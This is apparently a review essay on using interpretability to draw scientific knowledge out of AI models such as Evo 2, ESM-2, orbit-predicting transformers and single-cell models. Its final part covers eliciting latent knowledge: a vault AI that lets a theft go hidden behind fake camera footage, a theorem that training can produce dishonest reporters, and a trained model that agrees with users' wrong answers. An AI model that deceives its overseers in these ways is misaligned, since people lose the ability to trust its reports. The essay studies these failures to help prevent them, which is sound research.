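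SANDBOX may show whether Prima Mente's approach helps memory clinics, but it does not directly test fragment length. According to the Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX*, an ethics committee reviewed the study in March 2025, ten months before Goodfire published its result. The study combines a protein test, epigenetic markers (chemical marks on DNA such as methylation), online cognitive tests and AI risk assessment. If the combination works, the protein test alone might be mostly responsible. A direct test would apply the eleven-ingredient formula, fixed in advance, to several hundred new people and check whether it improves on the protein tests doctors can already order.

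The Alzheimer's study has produced a new hypothesis with some support. Fragment patterns probably change in some way in the disease, since separate groups have reported such changes. It is not yet known whether this formula detects the change or what causes it.

### Known biology found again

Evo 2 is a foundation model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. It can generate new genomic sequences and predict which mutations are harmful, and no person could do either just by reading DNA. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), a Goodfire team led by Michael Pearce compared the model's activations for DNA from different species of bacteria. The activations lie on a curved surface, and the distance between two species tends to match how far apart they are in evolution. For this to work well, the distance has to be measured along the surface,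 just as the flying distance from London to Sydney follows the Earth's curve and not a straight line through the planet.

Nobody had given Evo 2 an evolutionary tree, so it is striking that the model organizes its data as biologists do. This is still a rediscovery, because the test was whether the model agreed with a tree that biologists had already built. Related species also have similar DNA, so a model that groups similar sequences will automatically reproduce some of the tree. The places where the model and the tree disagree would be the most interesting. Either could be wrong in each case, and determining which would require further evidence about the species.

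Goodfire has since worked with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, on predicting which mutations are harmful. On its sales page, Goodfire advertises predictions with explanations for all 4.2 million entries in ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants, and state-of-the-art accuracy on 839,000 of them. Goodfire disclosed in a press release that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology. Accuracy on variants whose effects are known supports the predictions, but it doesn't show that each explanation gives the true reason a variant causes disease.

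Research on protein models has produced more practical results. Meta's ESM-2 learned a great deal about protein structure and function by learning to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2's activations. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that corresponded to known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. At most 46 of a layer's individual neurons clearly matched such concepts. The features covered up to 143 different concepts, compared with up to 15 for the neurons.

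Some features were active on proteins that lacked the expected label in Swiss-Prot, a widely used protein database. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry did not mention the pattern, but another database had recorded it. Such suggestions are useful because databases contain far more proteins than people can check by hand, and each suggestion takes little work to verify.

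Features with no known counterpart are more promising sources of new biology, but harder to use. Simon and Zou had a language model propose descriptions for some of them, and found that the descriptions could help predict where else a feature would be active. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used similar features to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. Some of the features that helped matched known causes, and the researchers suggested that others, still unexplained, might reflect unknown mechanisms. To turn one of these into a discovery, a biologist would have to alter the protein where the feature is active and measure the effect.

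### New facts from simpler tools

In the cases with the best independent confirmation, researchers measured which parts of the input a network was sensitive to. They did not use mechanistic methods or determine how the network got from input to output.

Eye doctors cannot tell from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, whether a patient is male or female. Researchers at Google showed in 2018 that a neural network could, with an AUROC of 0.97. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues set out to learn how. They trained their own network and made heat maps of the areas in each photograph that most affected its answer. A heat map can highlight a patch of blood vessels, but it doesn't show which feature of the vessels matters. So the researchers themselves had to list what might differ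 between male and female eyes, and they came up with 14 possibilities.

They then measured all 14 in photographs that had not been used to form the hypotheses. Nine showed significant differences. They tested those nine again on another new set, and five held up. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more junctions and branches, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker. If all nine hypotheses had been false, fewer than one on average would have passed a second test at the usual 5% threshold, so five is far more than chance would explain. But the four vessel measurements overlap, so they amount to fewer than four separate discoveries.

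Finally, the team taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors had done no better than chance, or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterward, they did significantly better. Unlike the chess grandmasters, they could put what they had learned into words and pass it on to a colleague.

Predicting a patient's sex from a retina has no medical use, but the researchers chose the task because the right answers are easy to obtain. The study established new facts about eyes but not how the network works, and the network may rely on other differences that nobody thought to write down. This doesn't matter much to someone who wants to learn about eyes, because the measurements don't depend on the network.

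The other case comes from knot theory, the branch of mathematics that studies closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by numbers that stay the same however someone bends the loop. One of these, the signature, comes from algebra, while others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an unknown connection between the two kinds. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it did much better than chance. Mathematicians can compute a signature directly, so they didn't need the predictions, but no known theorem explained their accuracy.

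The team then calculated how strongly the output depended on each input. This is the same gradient idea that Goodfire used, but applied to the measurements fed into the network instead of to features inside it. Three measurements stood out, and a new network given only those three was nearly as accurate. They describe the shape of a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot, and mathematicians write them as a real number λ and the two parts of a complex number μ. Working from this clue, the mathematicians on the team defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

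$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)$$

Re means the real part. For example, if λ = 10 and μ = 2 + i, then λ/μ = 4 − 2i, so the slope is 4. The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature, so the signature in this example would be about 2.

The next question was how large the error could be. The team conjectured that it was at most a constant multiple of the knot's volume, another geometric measurement, plus a constant. Several large collections of knots agreed with this. The conjecture was nevertheless false, and the mathematicians constructed counterexamples themselves. They went on to prove a corrected version, in which σ is the signature and c is a fixed number:

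$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c \cdot \text{vol}(K) \cdot \text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The added term, inj(K), is smaller when the space around the knot contains very short loops, so the formula allows a larger error for those knots. This term was among the next most important measurements in the network's ranking. The ranking helped the mathematicians choose which measurements to study, but the network, trained on ordinary examples, did not reveal the rare knots that disproved their first conjecture.

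## Whether an accurate model contains the law behind its data

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move around the Sun in ellipses. His rule predicts where a planet will be next year, but it can't predict the path of a comet that Jupiter pulls off course. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation covers the comet, the planets and a falling apple with one formula, and Kepler's ellipses follow from it. A neural network could learn to predict planets as well as Kepler did without containing anything like Newton's formula. In that case, a researcher who searched its activations for the law wouldn't find it.

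Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) turn this possibility into a general objection in *From Observation to Insight*. They write that interpretability research is "about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Training rewards a network for correct predictions however it reaches them, and it can reach them through a large collection of local regularities. They argue that networks often lack reusable mechanisms, meaning rules that hold across many different situations, and that no tool for reading networks can recover a mechanism the network lacks. Their main evidence comes from models of planetary orbits and gene activity.

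### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

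The team fine-tuned the network, which means training it a little further on a new task, and studied how it generalized from a few examples. They didn't look inside it. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn to predict quantities that depend on masses, positions and velocities. This one often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states. When the team supplied the true gravitational force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, the model poorly predicted the force at the other points.

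To find out what law the model was following, if any, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search tries many combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, and favors those that are both accurate and simple. The team fine-tuned the model on forces from 9,000 simulated systems and ran the search on its predictions for new ones. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them:

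$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The search returned five different formulas for five samples of predictions, all of them wrong. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

This formula leaves out the star's mass and its distance from the planet. The planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so with masses measured in Suns, the right-hand side is practically constant at about 0.54.

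As a control, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law all five times. A learner given the right variables could therefore do the task, but the transformer had to work them out from trajectories.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and test set, and a formula search on erratic predictions may return a different formula each time. The formulas show that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, though they are weak evidence that the network contains five separate laws.

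A model that fails such a test may still contain the law. The team also gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the rest were poor, though all three could have stated Newton's law if asked.

The team's results on the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn only as much about the board as its original task requires, instead of a general rule. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the team fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but its boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones.

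### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and attributed the earlier result to fine-tuning, which changes a network's weights and can overwrite what it has learned. They instead kept the trained network's weights fixed and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the network's own estimates after fine-tuning. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had already done much of the computation of force.

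Testing a network by fine-tuning it can also overstate what it had already learned. The team's networks predicted a simulated supernova explosion badly, and probes found almost no information in them about its energy. A fine-tuned network still estimated the energy fairly well, because it had learned to do so during fine-tuning.

The reply is only partly convincing. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our solar system, but star masses varied tenfold in the test that produced the five wrong formulas. Their symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave roughly 0.1/r² plus an unexplained sine term. This has the right dependence on distance but lacks the product of the masses. Like any probe, theirs also needed labeled examples, in this case labeled with the true force.

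In another of their results, from a simulation of turbulent gas, the search found that energy equals 1.48 times pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. The match is less impressive than it looks because the probe had learned from energies calculated with the true formula. If the probe worked at all, a search on its outputs was likely to return something close to that formula.

### Two past positions or a hundred

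In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the transformer's design. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors, and it did so only roughly. When Liu's team read positions back from the codes, a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without an accurate measure of distance, a network can't compute a force that depends on distance.

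They trained new models on plain coordinates from simpler simulated orbits, and added noise to the inputs so the models would learn to correct their own errors. These models predicted well, but whether they represented forces depended on how many past positions they took as input. The table gives the share of variance the best probes explained.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
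|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a hundred positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would. With two, it has to do something closer to Newton's calculation. If the time between positions is a short interval Δt, then

$$\text{next} \approx 2 \times \text{current} - \text{previous} + \text{acceleration} \times \Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the rest is due to gravity. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. In one step it moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20) in the next step, but it arrives at (0.98, 0.20). The difference of 0.04 toward the Sun is the acceleration times 0.2². A model that predicts this step correctly has in effect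 computed the force.

The model that received more past positions made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who kept only the most accurate model would have discarded the one with the cleaner representation of force. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs exactly two. Every star in their data had the same mass, so the models never had to learn how mass affects gravity.

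The result also shows a gap in Posner and colleagues' argument, because a network that lacks the general law can still contain knowledge. The ellipses in the hundred-position model are knowledge about planets, and an astronomer in 1600 would have learned a great deal from them.

### Genes that are active together

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Biologists hoped to use them to learn which genes regulate which others. One approach assumes that a strong attention score between two genes means that one regulates the other, but the score may only reflect that the two tend to be active together. If gene A switches on both B and C, the activity of B and C rises and falls together, but turning down B does nothing to C.

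Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, checked attention scores against experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. Geneformer's scores identified the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.704. Correlation between genes, which requires no model, scored 0.703. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell scored 0.881, even though that ranking is the same whichever gene the biologists turned down.

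Three such simple statistics together scored 0.895, and adding attention changed the score by less than 0.001. In a second type of cell, attention clearly beat correlation but again added almost nothing to the simple statistics. Kendiukhov also disabled the 50 of the 324 attention heads whose scores best matched known gene regulation. This had no significant effect on the predictions, while disabling 20 random heads made them slightly worse.

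These tests concern attention, and the information could be elsewhere in the network. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study had no decisive positive control, meaning a case where the tests recovered regulation known to be there. But Posner and colleagues cite a separate study of the models' full predictions, in which the foundation models predicted the effects of altering genes no better than simpler methods did. A model that can't predict these effects probably contains little knowledge of their causes to extract.

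### A small program taken from scGPT

In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026), the same author, Kendiukhov, did extract something useful from scGPT, a small program that arranges blood cells by how far they have developed from stem cells. The program multiplies a cell's gene activity by weights copied from scGPT's attention heads and records how the result differs between early, middle and late layers. A small adaptor then compresses the 2,400 recorded numbers to ten. Kendiukhov trained the adaptor to make the distance between two cells match the number of developmental steps between them on a map drawn by biologists.

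The program's ordering of cells from new donors correlated with their known stage of development at 0.439 on average, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the best of the established methods. The program was also the best at distinguishing two kinds of T cell, though other methods did better on several other measures. A version that used only one of scGPT's 96 attention heads classified cells about as well.

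This work is promising, but it has a single author and needs independent replication. The adaptor was trained on the same biologists' map that defined the right answers, whereas Palantir infers its ordering from gene activity without such training. A small network trained directly on gene activity identified developmental stages better than the extracted program but was worse at telling the T cells apart. scGPT's weights therefore seem to help with some fine distinctions, but they may not account for the whole lead.

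The statistics are also weaker than they look. The 88 comparisons reused only 15 test donors. The average of 0.439 ignores direction, and it falls to 0.249 if backward orderings count as negative. The underlying pattern replicated in two outside collections of cells but not in a third, which came from lungs.

Kendiukhov then split a compressed version of the program into 64 factors and removed each one in turn. The four most important factors accounted for 66% of the total damage, and they matched known groups of blood-cell genes. But with only those four, accuracy at assigning cells to the main branches of development fell from 82% to 57%.

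The two studies are compatible. Knowing which genes are active together may be enough to tell a young blood cell from a mature one, but it isn't enough to predict what will happen when a gene is turned down. The extracted program is a new tool for placing cells on a map that biologists already had.

### What the successes had built in

In earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite, Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a graph neural network trained on orbits. This kind of network represents each body as a point and computes how pairs of points affect each other. Its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, which describe how a body responds to a force, and left the network to learn how the force depends on the bodies.

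In every success so far, people supplied part of the answer. Lemos's team supplied the laws of motion, Liu's team the two-position limit, Internò's team the true forces, and Kendiukhov the map of development. Vafa's transformer had no such help, and its test was harder because it had to apply the law to a new task, not just contain information about force. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most. Liu's comparison between two positions and a hundred is the clearest evidence that design matters, because only the number of positions changed.

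Researchers looking for an unknown law can't build in its details, but they may be able to use weaker hints. A physicist who doesn't know the law governing a system might still guess that the system's future depends only on its recent past. Symbolic regression relies on a similar hint, that the right formula is short. It also needs someone to choose the variables. Posner and colleagues note that its successes are mostly rediscoveries of known equations for isolated physical systems.

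They propose training networks to favor reusable mechanisms from the start. Training would penalize complexity as well as wrong predictions, and would reward a network for using the same mechanism in different systems. Suppose a rule takes 10 units to describe and each planet's mass and position take 2. Describing twenty planets with a separate rule for each would take 240 units, while describing them with one shared rule would take 50. If both versions predict equally well, training would favor the shared rule.

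No existing system does all of this. The closest they identify is COMET, which learns a library of modules and selects one to apply to each object, but it handles only interactions between pairs of objects and doesn't yet scale. They also accept that larger predictive models might develop reusable mechanisms without special training.

Even a network that contains a short, general formula could be wrong about the world. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a mechanism found in a model at first provides only hypotheses, because the model may compute its predictions by a different process from the one that produced the data. Researchers should test those hypotheses with new data, experiments or measurements, and where possible without the model, as the retina researchers did when they measured blood vessels in new photographs.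 The tests should also include cases where the hypothesis might fail. If someone extracted the ellipses from Liu's hundred-position model, data from more planets around the same star would keep confirming the rule, and it would take something like a comet passing close to Jupiter to show where it fails.

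## Theory: can a model be made to report what it knows?

An overseer who asks an AI system whether a program contains sabotage has to depend on the system's answer, and may never get the kind of correction that astronomers can get when a comet departs from Kepler's ellipses. If the system has already worked out the truth internally, people could try to train it to report that truth, but they can only reward answers that look right to them.

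### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the ELK problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond using machinery too complicated for people to operate. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people approve of. People can't follow most of the sequences, so they judge the footage alone. But a sequence that stops a thief could produce the same footage as one that lets the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens.

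To predict the footage of the picture correctly, the predictor has to take the theft and the trick into account, so its activations should contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues would add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They would train it on easy cases, such as thefts in full view, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones.

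Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
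|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can't label hidden thefts correctly, so the training data leaves them out, and the two reporters give the same answers on every training example. If the labelers make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

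Better data only partly helps. A trusted person could tamper with the camera and then supply the correct label, which would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the vault's system might still exploit some effect in the camera's transistors that nobody understands, even with that help.

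Christiano and colleagues concluded that training probably has to use information beyond the reporter's behavior. They reached this view by rejecting each method as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it failed, so their argument does not show how often these methods would fail in practice.

### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) turns part of this argument into a theorem. Its example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports, so these measurements are observable to them. Sunshine is latent, meaning that nobody measures it directly. A good model can often infer it from its effect on the measurements, but the developers can't check the model's answers against the actual sunshine. The reward they give the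 model therefore can't depend directly on sunshine.

An answer is honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. If Y is the sunshine, the answer y is honest when

$$\Pr_{\text{model}}(Y=y \mid \text{observations}) \ \ge\ \Pr_{\text{model}}(Y=\hat y \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every other answer } \hat y$$

An answer is truthful if it matches the world. A model that assigns sunshine a 60% probability is honest when it answers "sunny", even if the day turns out gray. A model is robustly capable if it finds the highest-scoring way to answer under all the conditions being considered. For example, if the wind gauge jams at zero and the reward depends on the real wind, such a model stops relying on the gauge.

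The theorem adds an evaluator, whose judgment of the right answer determines the reward. In an invented example, the evaluator assumes it was sunny whenever the report shows no rain, and the developers train the model in a region where this is always true. The model might then acquire either the goal of giving the most probable answer about the sunshine or the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals produce the same answers and earn the same reward in the training region, so a model with the second goal is robustly capable there and has a perfect record.

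The developers then use the model on a foggy coast, where many days are dry and gray. The evaluator would judge these days sunny. An honest model that infers fog from the temperature and wind answers "not sunny", while the other model answers "sunny". If the training procedure selects models only by how well they do in training, it may produce either one. Perfect feedback about temperature, rainfall and wind can't prevent this, because both models answer those questions correctly. More reports from the training region wouldn't prevent it either.

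Friedl and colleagues also proved a stronger result for an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. If the training data includes foggy days and the evaluator calls them sunny, an honest model loses reward on those days, so every robustly capable model is dishonest. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator mismarks one answer in 20 at random, the most probable answer still earns the most reward on average.

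### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. The proof shows that a dishonest model with a perfect training record exists, and the assumption means that training could produce it. But real training reaches some solutions more easily than others. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce a dishonest model.

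In a small experiment, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*) trained a language model to judge users' answers to one-digit sums, with a reward that often encouraged it to agree with wrong answers. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When tested with a description of a strict evaluator, which it had not seen in training, the model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. But in three of nine runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the model went on agreeing with users. The team could identify the failed runs because anyone can check a one-digit sum, but the owner of the vault could not identify such a failure.

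The theorem also requires the evaluator to be wrong under some conditions outside training, because a model that imitates an evaluator who is always right is truthful. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model makes no mistakes about what it observes, that it has the same variables as the developers, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. Their result on predictable mistakes also requires that the model's answers don't affect the world it is describing.

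They also identify conditions under which developers can encourage honesty. If the observations determine the answer and the model is capable enough, its honest answers are the same as the truthful ones, so rewarding truthful answers also rewards honesty. This condition is strict because the observations must determine the answer with certainty, and temperature, rainfall and wind rarely do that for sunshine. Rewarding truthful answers can also encourage honesty when the model lacks the information to be right every time, provided that the check on its answers is infallible. For example, if a perfect video review scores every call a soccer referee makes, the referee does best to call whatever seems most likely. Neither condition helps an overseer who can't check the answers that matter.

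### Does looking inside escape the theorem?

In theory, a model can be made to report what it knows. Two models that behave identically in training may have different activations. A developer who could read the models' beliefs from those activations could reward only the honest one, so training would no longer treat the two the same. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback, but leave the method to future work. They also point out that knowing how a model represents the world would help predict what it will do in new conditions.

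The same ambiguity can return in the tool that reads the activations. Suppose that two of the vault predictor's activations represent whether the diamond is there and whether a viewer would think so:

| Case | Diamond is there | Viewer would think so | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Obvious theft | −1 | −1 | No |
| Hidden theft | −1 | 1 | None available |

A probe with the weights (1, 0) fits both labels, and so does one with the weights (0, 1). For the hidden theft, the first gives −1 ("no") and the second gives 1 ("yes"). Even with access to the model's internals, the researcher can't tell which probe reads the model's belief about the diamond.

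This is likely to be harder in a language model. People write what they believe, so a model that predicts their text has to represent common beliefs, including false ones. It may also represent what an expert would say or what a particular user wants to hear. These views agree with the truth on most questions that people can label, so some researchers have looked for a model's beliefs without using labels.

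Changing a model's activations might distinguish its belief about a fact from representations that only resemble that belief. Christiano and colleagues treat it as evidence that a model knows a fact if part of its computation tracks the fact and this improves its predictions. In the vault example, changing the activation for the diamond's presence should change the reading the model predicts for a scale under the pedestal. Changing the activation for what a viewer thinks should instead change whether the model expects a call to the police. This test needs no labels for hidden thefts, but someone must know which predictions should depend on the diamond, and a clever thief could fake the scale's reading.

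Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties based on how a reporter computes its answers. Penalizing complexity might favor a translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over a human simulator, which needs a model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets larger. If the predictor represents a room atom by atom, the rule for finding the people in it could be more complicated than a model of how a person would count them.

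Another proposal is to penalize reporters that use the last stages of the predictor's computation. This could count against a human simulator, which needs the predicted footage, because the predictor may compute that a theft happens well before it computes the footage. But a thief might disable the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody could notice. The predictor can then compute that people will be fooled before it computes whether the diamond is gone, so the penalty favors the human simulator.

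A third idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator distinguishes situations that look the same on camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* notes that a reporter could earn this reward by randomizing its behavior.

None of these penalties works in every imaginable case, though one might work for a particular model. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a method for the worst case exists.

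### Questions with no counterpart inside the model

The vault and weather reporter examples are simple in that the model has internal states that correspond to "diamond" and "sunshine". Friedl and colleagues assume such states exist, and acknowledge that it may be unclear what an honest answer would be if the question matches nothing in the model. This concept mismatch is a deeper obstacle than the theorem, because even a perfect method for reading beliefs can't find a belief that the model doesn't have.

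Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes long-term predictions about society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what individual people want. An overseer might ask it whether people will be happy under some policy. The system could predict what people would say about their happiness, but its forecasts might not depend on anything that corresponds to happiness. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which people wouldn't recognize a model's internal categories as concepts.

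Sometimes a question relies on a mistaken human concept. People once blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Suppose they ask a model that represents viruses whether miasma was present at a party where ten guests caught the flu. "No" is correct by modern science, but "yes" would tell them that something at the party made the guests ill, which is what they want to know. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, "no" would clearly be the better answer. Christiano and colleagues regard exactly where to draw the line between "yes" and "no" as a philosophical question and leave such cases out.

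Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", meaning questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. It doesn't include explaining new concepts. If the vault's system hides a theft with unfamiliar physics, a successful reporter would reveal that the diamond is gone but wouldn't explain the physics. They think this could be enough for safety, since people could reject any plan that leads to a theft. It isn't enough for extracting knowledge, because people would most like to learn the facts they lack the concepts to ask about.

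### Concepts that the world imposes

The main reason for hope is the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the researcher John Wentworth. According to this hypothesis, the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds come to use much the same ones. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the next gear's movement requires little more than the angle through which the first has turned. An AI system that predicts machinery well would probably represent that angle too.

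Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as the left and right halves of a box of gas, and let Λ be a concept, such as temperature. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

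The first equation means that once the temperature is known, the details of one half reveal nothing more about the other. The second means that either half is enough to work out the temperature. In practice both hold only approximately, and the proof allows for small errors.

Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature, while Bob uses other concepts that also account for everything the two halves of the gas have in common. If they make the same predictions about the gas, Bob's concepts must determine the temperature. Anyone could read the temperature from either half, so it is part of what the halves share, which Bob's concepts account for. This is guaranteed only for natural latents. Bob could use the complete state of either half as his concept, so Alice's concept must be recoverable from each half alone.

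Many useful concepts are not natural latents. Suppose two towns, each either sunny or cloudy, have the same weather on 90% of days. Anything that could be worked out with certainty from either town's weather alone would have to be the same every day, so it couldn't explain why the towns usually match. The towns' weather therefore has no exact natural latent, and with a 10% mismatch, any approximate one is poor.

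The proof is also hard to apply to superhuman models because it requires people and the model to make the same predictions, and they disagree on the questions where the model is better. However, if people later develop a theory that predicts as well as the model and explains the same connections, that theory must contain any natural latent the model uses. But the proof doesn't supply the theory, and the translation could be too complicated for anyone to use. *Prizes for ELK proposals* also warns that searching for a translation that fits may return the human simulator.

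### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If the hypothesis is right, networks trained in different ways should represent the world similarly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that they do, and that the similarity grows as models improve, even between image models and text models. They proposed that models are converging on a shared representation of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

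One of their measures compares nearest neighbors. Suppose an image model places a photograph of a cat closest to photographs of a lynx, a tiger and a dog. A language model places the cat's caption closest to the captions for the lynx, the tiger and a sofa. The models share two of three neighbors, so they score 0.67 for the cat. The overall score is the average over many pairs of photographs and captions.

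*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the reported trend came from how researchers measured it. Some similarity scores rise when the lists of activations get longer, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models have more chances to match well by luck.

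To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues paired each photograph with the wrong caption and counted only similarity beyond what these mismatched pairs produced. The trend toward agreement on overall geometry largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were neighbors, but not on how far apart the neighbors were.

Later work again finds some agreement on a larger scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also examines the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), it found that larger models agree more on which inputs these links join, but the trend weakens if the links must also be close in length. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to. Shared neighbors suggest that models group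 things in similar ways, but they don't establish that any group is a natural latent or that people could understand it.

The best evidence from science comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. The representations of models that take a molecule as a string of text also partly matched those of models that take the positions of its atoms as input. But training data shaped the representations more than the models' design did, so some of the similarity may come from shared data rather than from the nature of matter.

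For structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. By the measures of overall similarity, these representations were more alike across models than those of familiar structures. Models can therefore agree because their representations all lack information, so a scientist who found the same unfamiliar feature in ten models would still need to test it. Scientists would also most want a model's help with unfamiliar structures.

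### Natural concepts that people don't have

Even if networks converge on the same concepts, they might all learn one that no person has. One participant in the discussion of *testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro* points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, which seems natural to people who have it. People today could be missing other concepts, and an AI system might find them first.

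Wentworth accepts that not every mind uses every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he claims that there is no continuous range of near misses between natural abstractions, so a few examples are enough to show which one somebody means. This would explain how children learn a word from a handful of examples. If it also holds for machine concepts, people could learn some that they previously had no word for.

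Another participant describes how hard this can be even between people. Traditional Polynesian navigators tracked their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took it for a refuge in case of trouble, although the island sometimes didn't exist. They misunderstood even though they had the same kind of brain as the navigators and could ask them questions. Researchers eventually worked out the method, so such a misunderstanding need not be permanent.

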